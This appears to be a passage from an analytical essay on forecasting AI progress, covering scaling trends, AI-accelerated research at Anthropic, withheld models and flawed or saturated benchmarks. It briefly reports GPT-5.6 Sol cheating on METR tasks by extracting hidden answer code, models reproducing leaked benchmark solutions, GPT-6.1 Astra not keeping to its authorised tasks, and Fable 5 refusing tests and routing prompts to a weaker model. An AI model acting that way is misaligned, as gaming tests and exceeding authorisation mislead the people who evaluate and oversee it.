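| OpenAI's curve for pass rates | Success on problems that small models sometimes solve | The same, and small models trained by the same method |
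| Ruan and colleagues' curve | Scores on harder tests | The 2028 model's scores on easier tests, or its compute and its family's efficiency |
| Snell and colleagues' emergence law | The loss at which a chosen ability appears | The date when a model will reach that loss |

None of these demonstrations was a forecast 18 months ahead. OpenAI registered its predictions during a single training run, and Ruan and colleagues tested theirs on models that already existed. The 2026 test of the Chinchilla formula measures forecasting distance in compute, not time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, also from 2026, forecasts scores over time, but only one period ahead, which is a year at most.

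The size of the increase in compute is probably not the main obstacle. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) estimates that the total compute spent on AI will grow about 1,000-fold between early 2025 and the end of the decade, or roughly fourfold a year. If the largest training runs grow at that rate, they will use about 8 times today's compute after 18 months and 64 times after 36. OpenAI's extrapolations covered larger factors, of 1,000 and 10,000.

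But OpenAI trained its small models by the same methods as GPT-4, and nobody outside the companies can do that for a model of 2028. The companies may not have chosen its methods yet. On the C4 constants, 64 times the compute would halve the part of the loss that a larger model and more data can remove. If the training method stays the same, this is a forecast of loss three years ahead, but it does not predict what the model will be able to do.

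Erdil thinks extending past scores works fairly well for tasks that AI systems can already do at some basic level, but fails for tasks they cannot do at all. He expects most of AI's future economic value to come from the second kind. He points to a table from 2016 in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and couldn't do. The table did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions, all of which were prominent uses of AI by 2025.

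For tasks on which current systems fail completely, Erdil proposes starting from the human brain, which learns them with roughly 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30. AI developers already use more compute than that, but they lack a learning method as good as the brain's. Erdil assumes that the total compute needed to find one is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between the amount used so far (estimated at 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations) and 10⁴⁵ operations, a physical limit on what evolution could have used. A 1,000-fold increase in compute would cover three of those 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives up to a 20% chance of finding such a method. He halves this to 10% for human-level AI by 2030 to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the figure should be significantly higher.

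The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely, for which there is little evidence. It also covers all human abilities at once, so it cannot help someone decide whether AI systems will be able to do a particular job in 2028. Before resorting to such an estimate, a forecaster can check whether a score of zero means that the ability is absent. Running the models thousands of times, or giving credit for partly correct answers, may reveal a success rate of one in a thousand, which the forecaster can use to start plotting a curve.

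## New methods, money and decisions: the causes a trend leaves out

A trend in AI scores results from a combination of computing power, training methods, data, investment and company decisions. Forecasters who extend the trend for two years assume that these causes will keep combining as they have so far. Since 2024 that assumption has mostly made forecasts too low, because new training methods and AI's own help with research have probably sped up progress. Shortages and deliberate pauses have the opposite effect, and in 2026 companies withheld from the public several models they had built.

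### How the causes act on one another

AI progress is a complex system, meaning its causes affect one another as well as the result. A company with a better model earns more and can buy more chips. It uses the chips to train a larger model and to run experiments that lead to more efficient training methods. The better model can also write the code for those experiments and produce practice problems for training the next one. How much of this happens depends on managers and investors, who act partly on what they expect AI to do.

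Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and has been growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so growth in the total speeds up as Anthropic's share increases.

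Suppose one company has revenue of 90 that grows 3.5-fold every year, and another has revenue of 10 that grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although each company's growth rate stays the same. Anyone who extends the total at its latest growth rate will guess too low each time.

Respondents to the AI Digest survey made this kind of mistake when they forecast about half the revenue that AI companies reached in 2025. Epoch AI found that many had extrapolated growth of two- to threefold a year. Even tripling the correct figure for the end of 2024 would have given less than two-thirds of the revenue the companies reached.

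### A new method: reasoning models

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the final answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Scaling laws for loss forecast how well a model predicts text, so they could not have predicted the gains from training aimed at correct answers.

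Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, shows the size of the change. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which answers directly, and the reasoning model o3 two days apart. GPT-4.1 scored 137.4 and o3 scored 146.8. According to Epoch AI, the best scores rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. The 9.4-point gap between the two models equals about 14 months of progress at the older pace.

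A forecaster who extended that older pace from April 2024, when the best score was 127, would have predicted 140 for November 2025, 19 months later. The actual best was 154. The 14-point error equals more than a year and a half of progress at the expected rate. Nobody made this forecast, since Epoch AI created the index later, but it shows how a sensible trend baseline would have performed.

Reasoning models may not explain the whole speed-up. Epoch AI dates it to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had already scored 132 on the index in May. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the date is uncertain too. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, which fits the arrival of reasoning models better. *General capability*, a forum post, objects that the size of a point on the index depends on modelling assumptions, so a claim that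 progress is "90% faster" depends on them too.

A forecast also depends on whether a new method gives a single jump or a faster trend. A jump of 9 points adds 9 points to the forecast for any later date, while doubling a pace of 8 points a year adds 16 points after two years and 24 after three. Epoch AI found signs of both effects in three of the four measures it examined, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. In early 2025, forecasters had only a few months of data to distinguish a jump from a faster trend.

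A faster trend of this kind may also slow down again. Developers at first used little of their compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total compute budgets. If reinforcement learning starts at 2% of the budget and its compute grows tenfold a year while the budget grows fourfold, it takes up half the budget after about three and a half years. After that, its compute can grow only slightly faster than the budget.

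The arrival of a new method only partly explains the surprise. When the AI Digest survey opened, o1-preview had been public for 11 weeks, yet respondents who answered before o3's jump on FrontierMath, from 2% to about 24%, still guessed far too low. They could have known about the method, but they underestimated how much it would improve results.

Erdil describes earlier forecasts that failed because people assumed the current method would last. In 2013 Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, assuming that programmers had to write rules for every contingency. Deep learning, in which the system learns from examples, made that assumption false within a decade. Economists then described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap, which fit the systems of 2012 to 2019 but not the ones that write text and draw pictures.

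Erdil's examples include two further changes of method in the 14 years since the rise of deep learning in 2012, namely generative systems and reasoning models. If such changes arrive at random at that rate, there is about a 25% chance of at least one in any two years. This estimate rests on only two events, so the true chance could easily be half or double that. A forecaster who simply extends the trend gives no weight to the possibility of a new method.

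### Efficiency gains over 24 months

Methods also improve steadily in small steps, which lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats overall capability as "effective compute", the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If efficiency doubles, a training run produces as good a model as twice the compute would have produced before.

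Nobody knows precisely how fast efficiency improves. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given performance at predicting text had halved about every 8 months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The table projects this range over two years, first for efficiency gains alone and then with training compute also growing fourfold a year.

| Compute needed halves every | Efficiency gain in 12 months | Efficiency gain in 24 months | Growth in effective compute in 24 months |
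|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold | About 50-fold |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | About 130-fold |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 28-fold | About 450-fold |

The highest yearly estimate is about three times the lowest, and over two years the difference grows to more than eightfold. Scores tend to rise with the logarithm of compute, so the difference affects them less than these ratios suggest. At the middle rate, developers would need about 20 months to reach the lowest figure in the last column and about 30 months to reach the highest. If nothing else changes, a forecaster who uses the wrong rate within this range is therefore wrong by roughly half a year of progress.

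People who extend a trend in scores avoid part of this problem, because past scores already include past efficiency gains. The problem returns when growth in compute changes, because they then need to know how much of the past progress came from compute. The 2024 estimate also concerns text prediction, so it provides little information about how efficiently developers can train reasoning models.

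### AI systems that speed up AI research

If AI systems help to discover better methods, the next systems arrive sooner and can help more. AI companies published striking figures about this in 2026. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

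Such figures measure activity, which can speed up much more than progress does. In July, METR (2026) examined what an eightfold increase in code at Anthropic implied about research, assuming the new code was as good as the old. Combining its calculation with Cotra's gives a rough link between code output and AI capability.

1. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula (the Cobb–Douglas function) gives an increase in each researcher's output of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8-fold.
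2. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute matter equally, efficiency gains speed up only by the square root of 2.8, or about 1.7 times.
3. Training compute contributes to capability as well, and AI help with research does not speed up its growth. On Cotra's assumptions, efficiency accounts for half to two-thirds of progress, so overall progress becomes about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

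METR considered its step a minimum because it counted only help with code. Still, the chain shows how eight times as much code could accompany a fairly modest increase in pace.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the same report was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a factor above two considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

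On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) strengthened the evidence for a doubling. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up.

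The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

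A doubling of pace also doesn't prove that AI caused it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and attributes about 80% of the present speed-up to AI. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. Readers can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees that AI is speeding up research but says it is hard to know by how much (full reply in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

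Employees' estimates are much higher. In informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Cotra calculates that researchers would need to be roughly ten times as fast to produce the doubling that METR found, and notes that this agrees well with the polls. The agreement is weak support, because her figure rests on a very simple model and METR considered the polls very poor evidence. In an earlier survey of AI users by METR (2026), respondents said that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, and forecast that it would multiply that value by only 2.5, compared with working without AI, in March 2027.

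Progress over the next two years depends mainly on whether AI's help grows faster than research gets harder. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Cotra points out that a company therefore needs an ever larger contribution from AI to keep up a doubled pace without faster growth in compute. Progress would gradually slow towards its old rate if AI's help stayed at tenfold. If the help keeps growing quickly, progress could accelerate further, and simple extrapolation would then give superintelligence within a year.

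METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and isn't confident. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes an expert workshop where some participants expected rapid acceleration, while others saw the use of AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Even if the current pace doesn't change, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 means that Anthropic will make as much progress in the next 24 months as it would have made in 2.6 to 6 years at the earlier pace. The uncertainty about efficiency in the previous part of this calculation was small by comparison.

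### Pauses, withheld models and shortages

Companies can also decide to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called on AI developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Anthropic then postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. In August, OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some of its training. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

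Delays of a few weeks have a limited effect on a two-year forecast. If a forecaster is sure that something will happen within 24 months and thinks every month equally likely, a six-week delay gives it about a 6% chance of missing the deadline, and a four-month delay gives it a 17% chance. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original date or the new one, so a forecaster can't easily tell how much a pause has moved the date.

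Withholding a finished model has a different effect, because the capability exists but the public can't use it. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. A 2024 forecast that Anthropic would have a model as capable as Mythos by 1 April 2026 would have been right if it covered any existing model, but wrong if it covered only models on general release.

The same distinction changes estimates of the pace of progress. METR's data included three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had published an estimate that its progress was 1.7 times as fast as before, and adding the newer models raised this to 1.9.

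Whether a forecast should include unreleased models depends on its purpose. They matter for forecasts of AI research, because their developer can already use them for that work, while most customers and employers have to wait for the release. Outsiders can test a released model on the day it appears, but they may learn of an unreleased one months later, or never. A forecaster who predicts a high score "by any model" therefore has to say whether a score the developer reveals after the deadline counts.

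Shortages of chips or electricity can slow progress even when every company wants to go faster. Data centres and power connections take years to build, so construction that has already begun determines much of the supply for the next 18 months. Supply in three years depends more on orders companies have not yet placed.

If a shortage cut growth in training compute from fourfold to twofold a year and efficiency kept improving as before, the efficiency estimates suggest that 24 months would bring roughly as much progress as 16 to 19 months did previously. The loss would probably be larger than that, because the researchers who improve efficiency need compute for their experiments.

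### Forecasts that change what they predict

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for ten years. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to about two years. Chip companies and their suppliers began planning around this pace, known as Moore's law, and from the 1990s they published joint roadmaps of what each new generation would require. Companies that expected their rivals to keep to the schedule had to keep to it too, which helped make the forecast come true.

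Suppose an industry would grow by 20% a year if nobody expected growth, and every percentage point of growth that companies expect leads them to invest enough to add half a point. If companies believe a forecast of 30%, the industry grows by 35%, but if they believe a forecast of 40%, it grows by 40%. The second forecast is right, but only because companies believed it. Expectations can't produce growth that physics rules out, however. Chips kept improving because physics allowed engineers to make their parts smaller, and a similar roadmap would not have doubled the speed of aircraft every two years.

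AI investment is also partly a cause of the progress that forecasters use it to predict. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the useful signals for forecasters, because investors put their own money at risk. But that money pays for the chips, so if investors lost confidence, progress would slow even if their earlier optimism had been justified.

A forecast of rapid progress could also turn out wrong because people believed it. Amodei gave the speed of AI's advance since the summer as one of his reasons for slowing down, and if enough companies or governments did the same, progress could fall short of the forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI's risks are like dice with fixed odds, since developers and governments can change the odds. A forecaster who gives a probability for 2028 is therefore partly predicting what developers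 and governments will choose to do.

### Whether the causes average out

A defender of trends can reply that progress has many separate causes, whose ups and downs largely cancel. Suppose 20 equally important causes contribute to a year's progress, and each contribution typically differs from its average by as much as the average itself. If the causes are independent, total progress typically differs from its average by only about 22%, which is steady enough for a useful forecast.

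The causes of AI progress are correlated, though, since a company with more money also has more chips, more experiments and better methods. If every pair of causes has a correlation of 0.3, total progress in the example varies by about 58%. Even with 1,000 causes, it would still vary by about 55%.

The argument works better across companies. If Anthropic postpones a model, OpenAI or Google may still raise the record, so a forecast of the best score by any developer is safer than a forecast for a single company. But a new method soon spreads to all of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after o1-preview. R1 scored four points higher than o1-preview on Epoch AI's index.

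## Tests that fill up or change before the forecast falls due

A forecaster who judges the pace of AI progress correctly can still badly mispredict a benchmark score, because the benchmark may not measure the same thing two years later. Scores on a hard new test often go from nearly zero to nearly perfect in less than two years. Testers also correct faulty tasks, change the software around the models or revise the scoring. In 2026, some of these changes moved a score as much as a year or more of AI progress would have.

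### Why a straight line misleads

Scores on a fixed set of tasks tend to follow an S-shaped curve. They rise slowly at first, when only the easiest tasks are within reach, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest tasks remain. Forecasters can roughly straighten this curve by replacing the score $p$ with its logit, the logarithm of the odds of success:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

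| Score | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −4.60 | −2.94 | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 2.94 | 4.60 |

On this scale, the steps from 5% to 50% and from 50% to 95% are equal. The step from 1% to 5% looks tiny but is larger than the step from 50% to 80%.

The choice of scale hardly matters for scores in the middle of the range, but it matters a lot for scores near the bottom. For the invented office benchmark, a logit line gives 64% and a straight line gives 62.5%. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, was about 5% in July 2025. By October GPT-5 Pro had raised it to 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Extending those two scores to September 2026 gives 42% on a straight line and 87% on a logit line. The actual best score was 98%.

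The logit line is very sensitive to luck in the low starting score, though. A score of 5% meant solving only two or three problems. Starting the line from two solved problems gives a forecast of 92% for September 2026, while starting it from three gives 70%.

Near the top of a test's scale, a straight-line forecast tends to be too high rather than too low. The best score on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and another eight months at that rate would bring it to 137%.

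### How long benchmarks last

FrontierMath Tier 4 went from its launch to saturation in about 14 months.

| Date | Model | Score | Logit | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | About 5% | −2.9 | Original |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | −1.9 | Original |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | −0.5 | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 2.0 | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 3.9 | Corrected |

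The June score comes from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, rose from about 3% to over 90% in about the time Tier 4 took to fill up. A two-year forecast made when either benchmark appeared would have fallen due after the scores were no longer useful for telling the best models apart.

A benchmark's useful life is shorter still, because very low scores don't separate models either. In October 2025 GPT-5 Pro led Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on FrontierMath Tier 4 by one problem, a difference Epoch AI didn't consider significant. The best scores were between 10% and 90% for only about nine months. Once the best score had passed 90%, a record of 98% a year later could mean that progress had stopped or that it had been enormous.

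### Faulty and leaked tasks

SWE-bench Verified checks a model's software repairs with tests that the model cannot see. Progress on it seemed to slow in late 2025, when the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) points to flaws in the benchmark as an explanation. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, those its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. One test, for example, rejected any repair that lacked a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description.

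The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that could not guess the hidden requirements would score at most about 84%. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey forecast 88%, above that ceiling, which makes the respondents' overestimate weaker evidence about AI progress than it seemed. They could hardly have known this. When Epoch AI analysed the survey, it put the share of flawed problems at 5–10% and doubted that these problems had held scores down.

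The ceiling also affects estimates of the pace of progress. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% multiplied the odds of success by 1.4 if the maximum score is taken as 100%, but by 3.5 if it is taken as 83.6%. Much of the apparent slowdown may therefore have come from the test.

Models can still exceed that ceiling, because they can pass a flawed test if its answer was in their training data. SWE-bench Verified uses public software that AI developers also use for training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each model reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash sometimes needed only the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a setting that the tests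 required but the description omitted, apparently learned from the software's release notes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review found 200 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks broken, while human engineers found 249. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable.

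Some of the broken tasks raise scores because their tests accept incomplete repairs. The other broken tasks, roughly a quarter of the benchmark, have tests that could reject a correct solution. A model that failed all of these would score at most about 76%, but the record was 80.3%. Models may have guessed some hidden requirements or found answers elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

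One way to check for leaks is to compare a model's scores on problems its developer has seen with its scores on problems the developer has not seen. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the ones OpenAI could not see. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 42% of the others. Neither result is good evidence of a leak, but the samples are so small that a leak could go undetected.

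### A corrected set of problems

Private problems can contain errors too. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version came out on 12 June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

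If all 19 had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% could then represent about 60% of the sound problems. Part of the rise from 38% in March to 88% in June therefore came from the correction, though the exact share can't be calculated from these figures. According to the posts collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. So the correction could upset a forecast of the score, but was unlikely to upset a forecast of which company would lead.

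The correction to FrontierMath also affects how far the LEAP panel underestimated progress. Most panellists forecast a score under 32%, and the 94% score that exceeded their forecasts came after the correction. On the original problems, the same performance might have earned as little as 54%. In that case, a forecast of 32% would still have been far too low, but by 22 points instead of 62.

Smaller changes had come earlier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a tenfold increase in November 2025 in the amount of text a model could process and write per problem, because newer models kept reaching the limit. In January 2026 Epoch AI also regraded two problems. Network faults affected eight of the 48 problems on which Epoch AI tested Grok 4 in July 2025, and Epoch AI generally marked those as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, which gave it a score of 2%.

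### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the same day in September, the model's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software around the model during a test) and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features.

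The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long sessions to preserve context. Even when ARC Prize switched off Astra's extra reasoning, the model scored 96.7% with this harness, compared with 35.2% with the standard one.

OpenAI had already argued that the standard harness held its models back. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the model could keep its reasoning and summarise its history. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its customers use. ARC Prize argues that the standard harness treats all companies' models alike, and that a future AGI should be able to manage with it.

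Both positions are reasonable, since comparing companies and measuring what customers can get are different aims, but mixing the two kinds of score makes progress look much faster than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of 3.0 over Sol on the logit scale. Changing Astra's harness while keeping its reasoning at the maximum setting raised its score from 62.7% to 98.6%, a gain of 3.7. Logits are unreliable so close to 100%, but on this measure the harness mattered at least as much as the new model.

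A forecaster in spring 2026 might have been asked whether any model would exceed 80% on ARC-AGI-3 that year. If the question did not name a harness, it would now have two defensible answers. ARC Prize has said it will publish both results with clear labels, which makes future questions easier to write but does not settle old ones.

### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

How a tester treats cheating can matter even more. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 50% success. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

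| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest reading is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about 18 months of progress, as long as the lead time of some forecasts these readings might be used to settle.

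METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. The wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It therefore used the trend to help interpret a measurement that a forecaster would have wanted to use to check the trend.

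### Withdrawn questions and unpublished scores

Some targets disappear altogether. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high during 2025. The median respondent gave this a 40% chance. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks it rated, so the survey's organisers could not settle the question or score any of the forecasts, however carefully they had been made.

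If a company can cancel the measure of its own product, the forecaster needs to specify how a cancellation will be scored. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the company drops a category, and a 50% chance that it raises the rating if it keeps the category. The forecast that the rating will rise should be 50% if cancellation voids the question, and 40% if cancellation counts as "no".

Developers also affect forecasts by deciding which results to publish. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all included ARC-AGI scores in documents about their models in 2025, so for a while forecasters could rely on those scores being published. But when Astra came out, the software developer Simon Willison noted that its rival Claude Fable 5 had no published score on ARC-AGI-3. Most of the benchmark results that put Astra ahead came from OpenAI. OpenAI has also stopped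 reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, so any forecast of the best score on that benchmark now depends more on results from other developers and independent testers.

Independent testing can fail too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that outside testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts and passed others to a weaker model. Even the survey's excellent result on RE-Bench rests on incomplete testing. The score of 1.13 that settled the question came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested.

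A forecast of a published record should account for both whether a model will be able to achieve it and whether someone will publish the result in time. If there is an 80% chance that some model will be able to pass a threshold by the deadline and, if so, a 75% chance that someone will test it and publish the result in time, the chance of a published pass is 60%. Selective publication can also push scores up. A model that has a 50% chance of solving each of 48 problems will average 50%, but a developer who runs it five times and publishes the best run can expect to report about 58%.

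### Whether a high score means the ability it names

A more basic objection to benchmark forecasts is that the score may not reflect the ability people care about. Experts have already been misled in this way by FrontierMath. After OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, expected it to easily win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that the smaller o3-mini then scored 32% with a programming tool and was nowhere near that standard. In a comment on the same post, someone from Epoch AI wrote that its own test of o3-mini had given 11%, and that the public could not get the higher performance.

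Glazer was right about the direction, though not the model, since other AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. AI systems have also succeeded on real problems as well as benchmark mathematics. By June 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had solved open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

But a system with a nearly perfect score on Tier 4 still could not do most research mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 of Erdős's open problems and a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 but only 3% on these problems. The low score is understandable, since no person had solved them either. Still, anyone who took Tier 4's label of "research-level mathematics" literally would have expected a much higher score.

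A benchmark's designers can also misjudge how AI systems will perform on it. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games the systems solved. But with OpenAI's memory features, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had also said in advance that a full score would not prove AGI. It kept to that view because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the outside world often lacks.

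Low scores can mislead just as badly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 although, according to OpenAI, it had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat a score as a measure of the ability the benchmark is named for, but a weaker reason to ignore rising scores, especially when they rise together on several tests with different formats. Someone who needs to know whether AI can do a job should forecast results on the job's actual work and use the benchmark as supporting evidence.

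### Choosing a target for three years from now

If a benchmark's scores rose as fast as those on FrontierMath Tier 4, they would go from 5% to 95% in about a year, and from 1% to 99% in about 19 months. At that pace, FrontierMath Erdős, which starts at 3%, would reach 95% in just over a year. It will probably last longer because open problems vary enormously in difficulty, but a low starting score alone will not keep a benchmark useful until 2029.

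- **Choose a scale with plenty of room at the top.** Tasks that range from minutes to months of work fill up more slowly than tasks of similar difficulty. Measures without a maximum, such as the cost of completing a fixed piece of work, avoid the ceiling entirely.
- **Give up something that made older tests convenient.** Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarises its advice for new reasoning tests, which is to drop at least one of four features: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading and tasks that human experts do better. FrontierMath Erdős drops the last. Its answers cannot have leaked when the test begins, because nobody knows them, and a computer program checks the proofs. Once someone publishes a solution, though, later models may learn it.
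- **Check some tasks by hand before forecasting.** If experts find that 15% of a sample reject correct answers, the realistic maximum is nearer 85% than 100%, and the threshold should be well below it.
- **Use tasks that developers cannot see.** Sarma and colleagues recommend private test sets with strict access controls, and benchmarks that add new questions every month. New questions may be harder or easier than old ones, so the tester should keep some of the old ones for comparison.
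- **Fix the conditions in writing.** Besides the number of attempts and the budget, the resolution criteria should name the version of the test, the harness and the treatment of cheating. The budget needs particular care, because $300 may buy far more computing in 2029 than it does now.
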